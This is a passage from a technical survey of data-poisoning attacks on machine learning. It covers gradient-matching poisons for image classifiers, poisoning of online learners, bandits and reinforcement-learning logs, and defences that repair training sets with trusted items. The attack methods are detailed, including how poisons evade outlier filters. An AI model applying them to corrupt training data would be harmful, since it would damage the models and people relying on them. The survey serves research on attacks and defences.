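Muñoz-González and colleagues had already attacked a whole network in 2017, in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*. They replaced the optimum with the actual steps of training. Gradient descent updates the weights by $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$, where $g_t$ is the slope of the training objective at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the step size. After $T$ steps, the slope of the validation loss $L$ with respect to a poisoned point $x_c$ is

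$$\frac{dL}{dx_c} = -\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left(\frac{\partial g_t}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top} v_{t+1}, \qquad v_T = \nabla L(\theta_T), \qquad v_t = (I - \eta H_t)\, v_{t+1}.$$

This multiplies by the Hessian at each step but never inverts it, and it doesn't require training to reach an optimum. For the ridge-regression student with $x = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, raising the label by 1 raises the slope at the optimum by 0.5. If the student starts at zero and takes steps of size 0.25, the slope rises by only 0.25 after one step, 0.375 after two and 0.4375 after three. An attacker who used the KKT value against a learner that stops after two steps would overestimate the effect by a third.

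The calculation runs from the last training step to the first, so it needs all the intermediate weights. Storing them would take too much memory for a large network, so the researchers recomputed them by running gradient descent in reverse. They also stopped training early, after 60 to 200 steps, when computing the attack.

Poison making up 15% of the data raised the error of spam filters trained on 100 emails to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and 25% for a network with ten hidden units. Ten poisoned images among 1,000 handwritten digits had no significant effect on a convolutional network with over 450,000 weights, but the same number raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3% in the same setting.

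Researchers still use this approach for regression. The attack in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) differentiates back through a fixed number of training steps and adjusts both the features and the answers of the poisoned points. A defender can also use gradients to distort the data from which an intruder tries to learn how a computer-controlled machine behaves, as in *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). The researchers trained 30 intruder models from different random starts. Among the models they kept, the computed distortions caused a larger maximum error on average than random noise of equal strength.

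### Matching gradients

Differentiating through a few training steps can be enough for a targeted attack. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained from scratch. The attack differentiates through two training steps and averages the result over 24 networks at different stages of training. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) reports that this takes as much computation as nearly 9,000 ordinary passes over the training data.

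Geiping and colleagues found a much cheaper method. An attacker who could insert the target image with the wrong label would simply let the network learn it. A clean-label attacker can't do that, but can make other images pull on the weights in the same direction. Let $a$ be the gradient of the loss on the target with the wrong label, and $p_i$ the gradient on poisoned image $i$ with its correct label. The attacker minimises

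$$1 - \frac{a \cdot \sum_i p_i}{\lVert a \rVert \,\big\lVert \sum_i p_i \big\rVert},$$

which is 0 when the directions agree and 1 when they are at right angles. The attacker needs only one trained network, whose weights stay fixed throughout, and never has to process the clean images.

The paper proves that if the gradient of the whole training loss stays aligned with $a$ and the steps are small enough, each step of ordinary training also lowers the attacker's loss. Nothing guarantees this alignment, because the attacker computes the match at only one set of weights. In a test on ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, the alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but became negative on clean data.

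The attack succeeded in 90% of trials on ResNet-18 when it altered 1% of CIFAR-10's training images by up to 16 brightness steps per pixel, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, it succeeded in 80% of trials after altering 0.05% of the images by up to 8 steps. Computing the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor, while MetaPoison would have needed over 500 days.

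The attack depends on anticipating how the victim processes images. Victims usually crop, shift and mirror their training images at random, and in one comparison this cut the success rate from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker simulated these transformations while computing the poison, the rate rose to 91%. The attack was also weaker against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose models the attacker couldn't inspect. In a test on one target there, with changes of up to 32 steps, the wrong label came first in only one of five runs.

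Filters that look for outliers did little better than guessing, because the poisoned images had features like those of clean ones. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the effect of any one example, helped, but lowering the attack's success rate below 15% reduced ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

*TraceGuard* (2026) looks for groups of examples that push the model strongly towards the same result. This signal is harder for the attacker to remove, because a small set of poisons can change a model trained on much more clean data only if they share such a push, so hiding it weakens the attack. The effects of clean examples, by contrast, are spread over many concepts.

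### The same attacks under common conditions

The success rates so far come from different networks, data sets and limits on the attacker. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced four attacks in settings close to the original ones, then changed one condition at a time. When the victim used the usual training algorithm (stochastic gradient descent) and randomly cropped and mirrored its images, the success rate fell from 92% to 51% for feature collision and from 88% to 19% for Chen Zhu's attack. Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time if the target photograph was mirrored after the attack. Some of the supposedly clean images were also badly distorted, including one of a cat that had become unrecognisable.

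The researchers then set up a common test with randomly chosen targets, 1% of the data poisoned, and changes of at most 8 brightness steps. The table shows percentage success rates on CIFAR-10, each from 100 trials. "Last layer" means that the victim trains only the last layer and keeps the others frozen. The clean-label backdoor puts a visible patch on distorted training images, while the hidden-trigger version gives training images features similar to those of patched images without showing the patch.

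| Attack | Close to original setting | Last layer, known network | Last layer, unknown network | Whole network from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Chen Zhu's attack | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope, a later variant | – | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26 |

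Most of these attacks barely worked on networks trained from scratch. Gradient matching worked more often, but its success rate was far below the 90% in its original experiments. The drop comes partly from the smaller pixel changes and partly from victim networks that differ from the attacker's. When Geiping and colleagues ran the benchmark themselves, poison computed on ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against ResNet-18 but only 8% against VGG11, an older design. Computing the poison on six networks of three types raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%.

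No attack was best in every setting. When a network was trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs, with 250 of the images poisoned, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of trials and gradient matching in 32%. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the percentage of poisoned data isn't a sufficient measure of the budget. With the percentage held at 1%, changing the size of the training set changed the success rates, and the effect varied between attacks.

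Average success rates can hide large differences between targets, as the 53% for random aeroplanes and 70% for doubtful ones suggest. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that success also depended strongly on which two classes the attacker chose. The original tests of Chen Zhu's attack had used only one pair, ships and frogs.

### Why it is harder to raise the overall error

A flexible network can learn one wrong answer without changing many of its other answers. This helps a targeted attacker but hinders an indiscriminate one, because the network can fit the poisoned examples and still classify clean inputs correctly. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu added as many mislabelled digits as there were clean ones, and the accuracy of two networks fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

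They also repeated the back-gradient attack on the full set of digits, with poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The attack took 2,153 hours and lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 points. Their own attack trains a second network to turn genuine images into poisoned ones with the same labels, so it can produce thousands of poisoned images at once. This attack lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on the digits and by 5.5 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

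Such small effects could mean either that the attacks were weak or that the damage wasn't possible. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, addressed this by asking how much poison a given target model requires. As in the KKT attack, the poison's pull on the weights must cancel that of the clean data at the target $w$. In logistic regression, each poisoned point can contribute at most about 0.28 to this along $w$, the same constant that limited a teacher's examples. With $g$ for the average gradient on the clean data at $w$, and $\epsilon$ for the ratio of poisoned to clean points, the attacker needs

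$$\epsilon \ge \frac{w \cdot g}{0.28}.$$

If the right side is negative, any amount of poison is enough.

Suppose all positive examples are at 1 and all negative ones are at −1. The target $w = -1$ reverses every answer and requires 2.6 poisoned points for each clean one. The target $w = -0.1$ also reverses every answer, though less confidently. It requires only 0.19 poisoned points for each clean one, but the attacker would have to place them 12.8 units from the origin. If a filter removes points more than 1 unit from the origin, the same target requires a ratio of 1.1. Least-squares regression has no such threshold, because a distant point can pull on the model without limit.

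For neural networks, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it covers only the last layer and the gradients in all the other layers must also cancel. Even if they do, training may end at a different model.

The 2023 attack, Gradient Canceling, first finds a target model by changing the network's weights directly until accuracy falls. It then searches for poisoned points whose gradients come as close as possible to cancelling the clean data's gradient at that target. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points and the amount of poison as a share of the clean data.

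| Data and model | 2022 attack, 3% poison | Gradient Canceling, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 100% | Estimated threshold for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 2.8 | 23.0 | 67.0 | 115% |
| Digits, convolutional network | 1.1 | 9.6 | 23.8 | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.5 | 13.7 | 18.3 | 129% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 4.4 | 13.2 | 20.2 | 108% |

Some of the networks' apparent resistance was therefore due to weak attacks. At 3%, the attacker is too far below the estimated threshold to expect to reach the target, but a model moved only part of the way there already performs much worse than the clean one. The thresholds in the table use the two-class formula, which predicted the results better than the minimum Lu and colleagues proved for ten classes. That minimum is only about a quarter as large.

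The larger losses also depend on pixel values that no real image in the training set has. When the researchers limited the poison to the range of the clean data, the loss for the convolutional network at 3% fell from 9.6 to 5.9 points. Sever, a filter that removes examples with unusual gradients, reduced it to 4.4. Stronger attacks may exist, and exact certification can't yet rule them out for networks of this size.

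## Learners trained step by step: poisoning as a control problem

Most of the attackers described so far prepared a whole training set before the victim began to learn. Many learners never have a finished training set and instead update the model as each item arrives, so an attacker can see the effect of one item before choosing the next.

When a learner trains step by step, the order of the items matters too. For example, a learner might have a single weight that starts at zero and moves halfway towards each label it receives. The labels 1 and then −1 take the weight to 0.5 and then to −0.25. In the opposite order, they leave it at 0.25. A batch learner that minimises the squared error on both labels would return 0 either way.

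### The model as state, the data as control

Control theory studies how to steer a system that changes over time, such as a vehicle, by choosing its inputs. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, treats the learner as the system to steer. The state is the current model $w_t$, the control is the next training item $u_t = (x_t, y_t)$, and the state equation is the learner's update rule. For a learner that takes one gradient step per item, with step size $\eta_t$, it is

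$$w_{t+1} = f(w_t, u_t) = w_t - \eta_t \nabla \ell(w_t; x_t, y_t).$$

The attacker chooses the whole sequence of items to solve

$$\min_{u_0, \dots, u_{T-1}} \; g_T(w_T) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_t(w_t, u_t).$$

The terminal cost $g_T$ is the attacker risk from the 2015 framework, and the running costs $g_t$ are the attacker effort for each item. Batch poisoning is the special case $T = 1$, where the control is an entire training set and the update rule is a full training run.

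With many steps, the attacker can use classical methods such as dynamic programming, which works out the best next item for every possible model, or Pontryagin's principle, which gives conditions that every optimal path must satisfy. Pontryagin's principle narrows the search but may leave several candidates. The problem remains hard with either method because the update rules of real learners are usually complicated and the attacker may not know them. Zhu's suggested general defence is to limit how far anyone can steer the learner.

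### Dragging an anomaly detector

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, derived such limits for a simple detector of network intrusions. The detector keeps a running mean of past traffic, accepts a new item if it lies within a distance $r$ of the mean, and updates the mean with each accepted item. The attacker can only send new items, and wants to move the mean far enough that the detector accepts a particular malicious request.

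The best item to send lies at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of that request. The detector would reject anything further out, and anything closer would pull less. If the mean starts from $n$ items and the detector keeps everything, the first attack item moves the mean by $r/(n+1)$, the second by $r/(n+2)$, and so on. After $i$ items, the mean has moved by

$$r\left(\frac{1}{n+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i}\right) \le r \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right).$$

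Each attack item is added to the data being averaged, so later items move the mean less, and the number of items needed grows exponentially with the distance the mean has to move. Nelson and Joseph first showed this in 2006. But a detector that keeps all its old items also adapts more and more slowly to genuine changes in traffic. If it drops one old item for each new one, every attack item moves the mean by $r/n$, so the distance grows linearly with the number of attack items. The table gives the approximate number of attack items for $n = 100$.

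| Distance to move the mean | All items kept | Old items dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 172 | 100 |
| 2 radii | 639 | 200 |
| 5 radii | 14,700 | 500 |

Kloft and Laskov hoped that a rule that drops the stored item nearest to the new one would resist poisoning better, since it preserves the variety of the data. In simulations, the mean still moved linearly, and it moved faster when the data had more features.

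These figures assume that the attacker sends all the traffic. Suppose instead that a share $\nu$ of the items comes from the attacker and the rest are genuine. When the mean has moved by $D$ radii, the next item pushes it forward by $\nu/n$ on average, while genuine traffic pulls it back by $(1-\nu)D/n$. The two effects balance at

$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the mean by at most 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. This limit holds only if the detector keeps accepting genuine traffic. As the mean moves, some genuine items fall outside the accepted region and stop pulling the mean back. Kloft and Laskov's defence therefore monitors the share of genuine items that the detector rejects, and stops the updates if that share gets too high. With a threshold of 0.5%, the limit in this example rises only to 0.058 radii.

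They tested the theory on real web requests and 20 kinds of exploit. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region, so by their calculation an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15% of the traffic. For one exploit, the calculated threshold was 15.2%, and in simulation the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. Supplying that share of the traffic is difficult on a busy website but easier on a quiet one.

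*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) gives certificates for online learners in a similar setting. Each item has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker, who sees the current model and can then choose any item from a permitted set. The certificates cover every such strategy, including those that adapt as learning proceeds.

### Why the greedy teacher is slow

The attacker who always sends the most effective next item also does best over the whole sequence against the running mean, because an item's pull doesn't depend on where the mean is. For most learners it does depend on the current model, and the greedy choice can then be a poor one. Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, showed this for a teacher who wants to take a least-squares learner from one model to another in as few steps as possible. The learner's update is

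$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,(y_t - w_t \cdot x_t)\,x_t,$$

with $\eta = 0.01$, and the teacher may use any input of length at most 1 and any label between −1 and 1.

A greedy teacher picks the example that brings the model closest to the target in the next step. Another simple teacher moves the model towards the target in a straight line. Lessard and colleagues compared both with the shortest sequences an optimisation solver could find.

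| Start | Target | Shortest found | Straight line | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 148 | 161 | 233 |
| (4, 0) | (0, 2) | 221 | 330 | 721 |
| (8, 0) | (0, 4) | 292 | 867 | 2,667 |
| (16, 0) | (0, 8) | 346 | 2,849 | 10,581 |

This is because the learner's weights shrink quickly but grow slowly. Writing $s$ for $w_t \cdot x_t$, one step changes the squared length of $w$ by about $2\eta s(y_t - s)$. A step can add at most 0.005, at $s = 0.5$ and $y_t = 1$, but at a length of 16 it can remove more than 5. The greedy teacher shortens $w$ because that reduces the distance to the target at first, and then has to lengthen it again in tiny steps. Growing from a length of 4 to 8, for example, takes about 9,600 steps. The best sequence in the last row can add no more than about 1.7 to the squared length in its 346 steps, so it must turn $w$ towards the target without ever letting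 its length fall much below 8.

(The published table has the starts and targets the wrong way round. Going from (0, 1) to (2, 0) would take about 600 steps at the very least, not 148.)

Lessard and colleagues also used Pontryagin's principle to prove that, in the limit of very small steps, there is always an optimal path that stays in a single plane, however many features the model has. This makes the search much easier. If the teacher computes the whole sequence in advance, though, small numerical errors still accumulate and the real learner drifts off the planned path.

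### Lowering every reward except one

Some learners choose which data to collect. In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly picks one of $K$ options and receives a noisy reward for that option only. For example, a news site might pick an article to show and count a click as the reward. The learner has to balance exploring options it knows little about with exploiting the one that has given the best rewards so far.

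Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, studied an attacker who sees each reward before the learner does and can change it. The attacker wants the learner to choose an inferior target option almost every time. The attacker can achieve this with few changes by leaving the target's rewards alone and lowering the rewards of all the other options until the target looks best. A good bandit learner then rarely tries the other options, and the attacker only has to change a reward when it does. Raising the target's rewards would also work, but the attacker would have to change the reward in nearly every round.

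One common learner, $\epsilon$-greedy, picks the option with the best average reward so far but occasionally chooses at random. If it makes a random choice in round $t$ with probability $1/t$, it makes only about ten in the first 10,000 rounds and about two more in the next 90,000. The attacker's total cost therefore grows like $\log T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. In a simulation with two options, the learner chose the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it. The attacker can work from the rewards observed so far, with a safety margin for noise, and doesn't need to know the true averages.

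The other learner, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus to each option's average that shrinks the more often it has tried the option:

$$\text{average}_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}}.$$

Here $N_i$ is how often the learner has chosen option $i$, and $\sigma$ is the noise level. If the attacker keeps the other options' averages at least $\Delta_0$ below the target's, the learner chooses each of them no more than about $2 + 9\sigma^2 \log T/\Delta_0^2$ times. A few large changes at the start can therefore control the learner for a very long time. In a simulation of 10 million rounds, UCB picked the better option only twice. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) proved the first lower bound on the total change to rewards needed to attack UCB, and gave an attack that matches this bound up to factors of $\log\log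 T$. It suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than learners that explore at random.

Jun and colleagues put no limit on how far the attacker could lower a reward, but a click count can't go below zero. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) analyses an attacker who must keep rewards within a fixed range and can only plant fake records in the log from which UCB starts. The hard case is a target that pays close to the minimum, because the attacker can't make the other options look much worse. The attacker then needs about

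$$\frac{T\rho}{R} + \frac{9\sigma^2 (K-1)\log T}{\rho^2}$$

fake records, where $R$ is the width of the reward range and $\rho$ is how far above the minimum the target must appear to be. The first term is for records that keep the target's average up during $T$ rounds of poor real rewards. The second is for low-reward records that shrink the other options' bonuses. At the best $\rho$, the total grows like $(T^2 \log T)^{1/3}$, and the paper proves that no such attack can do substantially better. Going from 1 million rounds to 10 million takes nearly five times as many fake records, whereas the logarithmic cost of the unbounded attack would rise by only about a sixth.

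### Forcing a policy

A bandit learner's choice affects only the current reward. In reinforcement learning, an action also affects the next state, which here means the situation the learner faces in its environment, not the state of the model. A policy picks an action for every state. To compare actions, the learner estimates $Q(s, a)$, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ plus the value of everything that follows, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for each further step into the future.

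Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, attacked a learner that estimates its environment from a log of past experience and then computes the best policy. The attacker may change only the logged rewards and wants the learner to adopt a target policy $\pi^\dagger$. This looks like another bilevel problem. But once the target policy is fixed, the values depend linearly on the estimated rewards $R(s,a)$ and transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$:

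$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, Q\big(s', \pi^\dagger(s')\big).$$

The attacker only has to make $Q(s, \pi^\dagger(s))$ exceed the $Q$-value of every other action in state $s$ by a margin $\varepsilon$. These constraints are linear, so the attack is a convex problem, and a solver can find its global optimum. Some change to the rewards always makes the attack succeed, provided that the log includes every action in every state.

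One of their examples has two rooms. Staying in a room gives a reward of 1, moving to the other gives 0, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. The attacker wants the learner always to move, with moving worth at least 1 more than staying. If the attacker lowers the reward for staying by $a$ and raises the reward for moving by $b$, always moving is worth $b/(1-0.9) = 10b$. Staying once and moving from then on is worth $1 - a + 9b$. The attack therefore needs $a + b \ge 2$, and the sum of squared changes is smallest when $a = b = 1$, which swaps the two rewards.

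Attacks on larger problems may require only small changes. Ma and colleagues redirected a simulated vehicle to a different destination by altering 400 logged rewards. Treated as a vector, the changes had length 0.73, compared with 113 for the original rewards. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026), the attacker alters the recorded states of a system without knowing how the system works. The attacker aims to ensure that any controller designed from the altered record leaves the real system unstable.

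The best attack changes if the victim learns while acting. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) point out that the attacker then has to intervene every time the learner takes an action whose reward the attack alters. In the two-room example, an attacker who raises the reward for moving has to change a reward by 1 in every round, because the learner now moves. The attacker could instead leave that reward alone and lower the reward for staying by 2. This is a larger change to the logged data, with a length of 2.8 instead of 2, but the attacker has nothing to alter once the learner always moves. They proved that with such an attack, the average change the attacker makes per step falls to zero for any learner whose total regret grows more slowly than time.

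The attacker could also change which state follows an action, but that isn't always enough. If every action in every state gives the same reward, no change to the transitions can make one policy better than another.

#### Environments that resist

Reward attacks can fail too. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test of whether they can succeed in environments where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. Suppose a shop chooses between a low, a medium and a high price, and the medium price's features are the average of the other two. Under any linear reward, the medium price's reward is then the average of the other two rewards, so it can't beat both, and an attacker can't easily teach the learner to prefer it.

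The test looks for altered linear rewards that make the target policy best by the largest possible margin, $\epsilon^*$, while leaving the rewards along that policy unchanged. If $\epsilon^*$ is positive, the attacker can succeed against any low-regret learner with total tampering that grows more slowly than time. If it isn't, attacking even a standard learner without special defences requires total tampering that grows in proportion to time. When applied to linear approximations of standard benchmark environments, the test also correctly predicted which were vulnerable. The proof covers only the linear models, so an environment that they fit imperfectly may still be open to attack.

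### Poison that arrives slowly

Much less is known about slow attacks on deep networks. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, lists both the poisoning of incrementally updated models and poison that accumulates over many updates as directions for future research.

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) considers a learner that trains on one task after another, and classifies attacks by how many tasks they poison and how large the changes are. Its defence checks each task against others, and the learner provably converges if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total number. This guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who poisons one task in twenty indefinitely. Kloft and Laskov's limit does cover a steady share of poisoning, but it allows a small permanent shift.

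*Online AutoML* (2026) tests adversarial training on five tree-based methods that learn from data streamed by internet-connected devices. At the highest poisoning rate, the best defended method had an F1 score (which balances missed detections against false alarms and has a maximum of 1) of 0.904 against flipped labels and 0.933 against added noise. Both attacks are crude, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the defense would work against an attacker who plans the whole sequence.

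## Repairing a corrupted training set with a few trusted examples

A teacher who can change labels can undo an attack as well as carry one out. Few defenders can check a whole training set, but many can check a handful of items. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) uses machine teaching to repair a training set with the help of these trusted items. It looks for the smallest set of label changes such that a learner trained on the changed data predicts the trusted items' labels correctly. In the 2015 framework's terms, the trusted items replace the attacker's target, and the label changes are the effort.

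### A clerk who distrusts newcomers

Suppose a bank wants to lend to anyone with savings above 2,500. A clerk has been requiring applicants who have lived in town for less than two years to have an extra 1,000 in savings for each year they fall short. The bank trains a hard-margin linear SVM on the clerk's decisions about twelve applicants.

| Years in town | Savings 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
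|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no (wrong) | no (wrong) |
| 1 | no | no | no (wrong) | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | yes |

A straight line separates the clerk's approvals from refusals, so the SVM fits all twelve decisions, and a filter for badly fitted items finds nothing.

A manager now checks two more applications, both with savings of 2,800, one from a newcomer and one from someone who has lived in town for two years. The manager says the bank should approve both, but the SVM refuses the newcomer. Any linear classifier that approves both must also approve someone with the same savings and one year in town, because that person lies halfway between them. If the classifier also favours higher savings, it must approve everyone with 3,000 or 4,000, which means changing exactly the three wrong refusals. A classifier that doesn't favour higher savings would require at least six changes,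 so changing those three is the smallest repair.

The repair corrects the applicant with one year in town, although neither trusted item has that feature. The trusted items couldn't have trained a classifier by themselves, since both are approvals.

The second trusted item matters even though the SVM already classified it correctly. With the newcomer as the only trusted item, another repair also takes three changes. It approves the newcomers with 3,000 and 4,000 but now wrongly refuses the applicant with 3,000 and two years in town.

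### From an exact repair to a list of suspects

With $n$ training items and two classes there are $2^n$ possible labellings, so Zhang and colleagues relax the problem. In regression, the method adds a correction $\delta_i$ to each label and minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j\, \ell(\theta; \tilde x_j, \tilde y_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i + \delta_i) \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|,$$

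where $\theta$ is the model that the learner produces from the corrected labels. The first term is the loss on the $m$ trusted items, each weighted by the expert's confidence $c_j$, which was 100 in all the experiments. The second asks the model to fit the corrected labels. The third keeps most corrections at exactly zero, for the same reason that an attacker who paid for absolute changes altered only one year of the lake record.

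In classification, the method gives each item class weights that add up to 1, such as 0.7 for "no" and 0.3 for "yes". The penalty is the weight taken away from the original label. The method flags an item when another class ends up with the largest weight.

This is again a bilevel problem, and the gradient comes from the implicit formula of the 2015 framework, applied to labels instead of features. Take the ridge-regression student with one training example at $x = 1$, a label of 2 and $\lambda = 1$, which learns a slope of 1. Suppose a trusted item at $x = 2$ has the label 4. The model predicts 2, so the squared error is 4. Raising the training label by $\delta$ raises the slope by $\delta/2$ and changes the error to $(\delta - 2)^2$. The error initially falls by 4 per unit of $\delta$. An influence function gives only this initial rate, while the repair method retrains and keeps adjusting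 the label until the error is close to zero.

For kernel ridge regression, the predictions depend linearly on the labels, and the problem is convex. The problem is not convex in general, so the descent may miss the smallest repair.

The method leaves the final decision to an expert. It starts with a penalty $\gamma$ just large enough to prevent any change. It then halves $\gamma$ repeatedly, collecting the items flagged in each round, until there are more than the expert is willing to check. Items flagged in earlier rounds rank higher, and within a round the larger corrections come first. The method also proposes a new label for each flagged item.

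### Loans, incomes and blurred digits

No public data set recorded which of its labels were wrong and what they should have been, so Zhang and colleagues had to simulate the errors.

| Data | Training items | Wrong labels | Trusted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| German loan applications | 340 | 96 | 40 |
| Adult incomes | 1,000 | 218 | 40 |
| Images of ten digits | 400 | 133 | 160 |
| Points on a sine curve | 100 | 24 | 3 |

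For the loans, they trained a classifier on applicants over 25 and counted every decision that differed from its prediction as an error, because earlier work had suggested a bias against younger applicants. They did the same for the incomes with a classifier trained on men. For the digits, they had a neural network label heavily blurred copies of the images, to imitate an annotator with poor eyesight.

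They compared their method with influence functions and with a rule that flags items whose label differs from that of the nearest trusted item. On the two-class problems they also tested an earlier label-noise detector and gave it the exact number of wrong labels in each class. On the loan and income data, their method found the wrong labels more accurately than the others did. On the digits, influence functions were almost as good at finding the errors but worse at proposing the right label. Their method corrected more than half of the 133 wrong labels within its first 200 suggestions.

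The sine curve example best shows what the second term of the objective adds. The researchers turned one of the curve's two peaks upside down and placed all three trusted items near one side of that peak. Influence functions and the nearest-item rule flagged only points close to the trusted items and missed half the errors, while the new method found errors across the whole peak. Its corrected values closely followed the sine curve, although the learner had no information about the curve's shape.

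It is less clear that the loan and income labels counted as errors were wrong, since in some cases the reference classifier must have been wrong and the recorded label right. The digit experiment also used two trusted items for every five training items, which is more than a few.

### When the smallest repair is wrong

Trusted items reveal an error only if the corrupted model gets at least one of them wrong. If the bank's manager had checked a newcomer with savings of 1,000 and a two-year resident with 4,000, the SVM would have classified both as the manager did, and the smallest repair would have been no change.

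An attacker who knows the trusted items can cause this deliberately. Suppose the clerk had made every decision correctly, but an attacker then relabeled the three refusals at 2,000 as approvals. The SVM's boundary would drop from 2,500 to 1,500, but the SVM would still approve both applicants with 2,800. Zhang and colleagues' experiments did not include such an attacker. Keeping the trusted items secret and replacing them regularly both help.

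The model can also get a trusted item wrong even when the training labels are correct. In the ridge-regression example, the training label of 2 and the trusted answer of 4 both lie on the line $y = 2x$. The model gets the trusted answer wrong only because the penalty shrinks its slope, yet the method would raise the correct label to nearly 4. Similar errors can occur when the learner is too simple or too flexible, or when the trusted items lie where there are hardly any training data. Zhang and colleagues advise looking for such causes if the expert finds that none of the flagged labels are wrong.

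When several repairs fit equally well, more trusted items can decide between them. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied data of which only a known share is genuine, possibly less than half. When less than half is genuine, no method can always find the right answer, because the fake data may look like genuine data from a different source. But an algorithm can often produce a short list of answers that includes a good one, and they expect about $\log m$ verified points to be enough to choose among $m$ candidates. Fifty times as many candidates would therefore require only a few more verified points, provided the candidates disagree on those points.

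Some errors are impossible to find without trusted items. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes an audit that needs only the trained model and its training data, and checks 5,000 examples in under half a minute. But no audit of this kind could prove the clerk wrong, because the same twelve decisions would be right if the bank wanted newcomers to have more savings.

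Relabelling can't repair a clean-label attack either, because the labels are already correct. The defender has to remove the poisoned items or alter their features. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses a small verified set that includes known poisons as well as clean items, and discards any training image that resembles the poisons more than the clean items. With 20 clean images, two from each class of CIFAR-10, and two known poisons, the method found on average at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded between about 270 and 510 clean ones. The targeted attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. Four backdoor attacks were harder to stop, and still worked on 13% to 46% of test images. When the verified clean images were chosen without regard to class, the method discarded at least 1,500 clean training images.

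### A teacher on every device

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. In *Robust Federated Learning via Collaborative Machine Teaching*, Han and Zhang (2020) make each device a teacher with its own corrupted data and, usually, a few trusted items. The teachers can drop items or alter their features as well as their labels.

Han and Zhang avoid the nested problem by working with each training item's weight in the learned model, like the weights $\alpha_i$ in an SVM. Each device adjusts its own items and their weights, then sends the server only their combined contribution to the model. The server adds up the contributions and returns the result, which the devices compare with their trusted items before the next round. A penalty pushes many weights towards zero, and the final model leaves out items whose weights are close to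 zero. Han and Zhang call the combined problem convex, but it generally isn't, because it contains products of unknown items and unknown weights.

They tested the method with five devices on several benchmarks. The table shows two of these benchmarks, each with about 50,000 items. Trusted items made up 1% of IJCNN and 0.1% of SUSY. The scores are AUC values, the chance that the model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

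| Data and corruption | Clean data | Trusted items only | All items, no repair | 2018 method on each device | Joint teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJCNN, 60% of labels flipped | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| IJCNN, 80% of labels flipped | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| IJCNN, strongest feature noise | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| SUSY, 60% of labels flipped | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
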